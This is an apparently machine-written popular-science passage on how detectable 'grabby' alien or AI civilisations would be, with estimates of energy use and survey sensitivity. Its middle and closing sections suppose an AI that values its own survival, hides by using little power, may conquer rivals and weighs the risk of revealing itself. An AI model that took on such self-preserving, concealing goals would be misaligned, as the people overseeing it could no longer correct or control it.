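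Even if nearly all civilisations stayed at home, the few that spread would hold most of the territory. So an AI that didn't want to conquer anything couldn't assume the same of the rivals it met.

They also expect quiet civilisations to be rare. Quiet civilisations would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than about 10,000 to one for our galaxy ever to have contained another quiet one. But their estimates change if expansion is hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without using enough energy for us to notice, and recommends looking for alien artifacts as well as waste heat. One proposal is to search existing images of the Moon.

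### Why an AI that only wants to survive might be invisible

An AI that measured its survival in years would have good reason to use very little power. If it kept a one-megawatt machine near each of the 100 billion stars in a galaxy like ours, the machines would together give off $10^{17}$ watts, less than the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Huang and colleagues' limits at 300 K are typically around $2 \times 10^{35}$ watts, about two billion billion times as much.

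Such an AI might not even dim its galaxy, unless it depended on fusion and put out the stars to save their hydrogen. If it did, surveys that start from lists of visible galaxies could miss it. Griffith and colleagues checked some known hydrogen clouds that give off little visible light and found no infrared glow, but we would expect the same result from an AI that used almost no power. The AI might also be dormant, waiting for a colder universe, as in the aestivation hypothesis.

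The surveys are much better at finding civilisations that use energy quickly than ones that use it slowly. An AI might use energy quickly if it discounted the future or was in an arms race, but not if it only wanted its fuel to last.

Suppose we start with a 10% estimate that a rival controls some nearby galaxy. If the surveys had an 80% chance of detecting such a rival, finding nothing should lower our estimate to about 2%. If they had only a 1% chance, our estimate should barely move, from 10% to 9.9%. An AI that feared a rival this hard to detect would have to send probes to look for it, and those probes might reveal the AI's own position.
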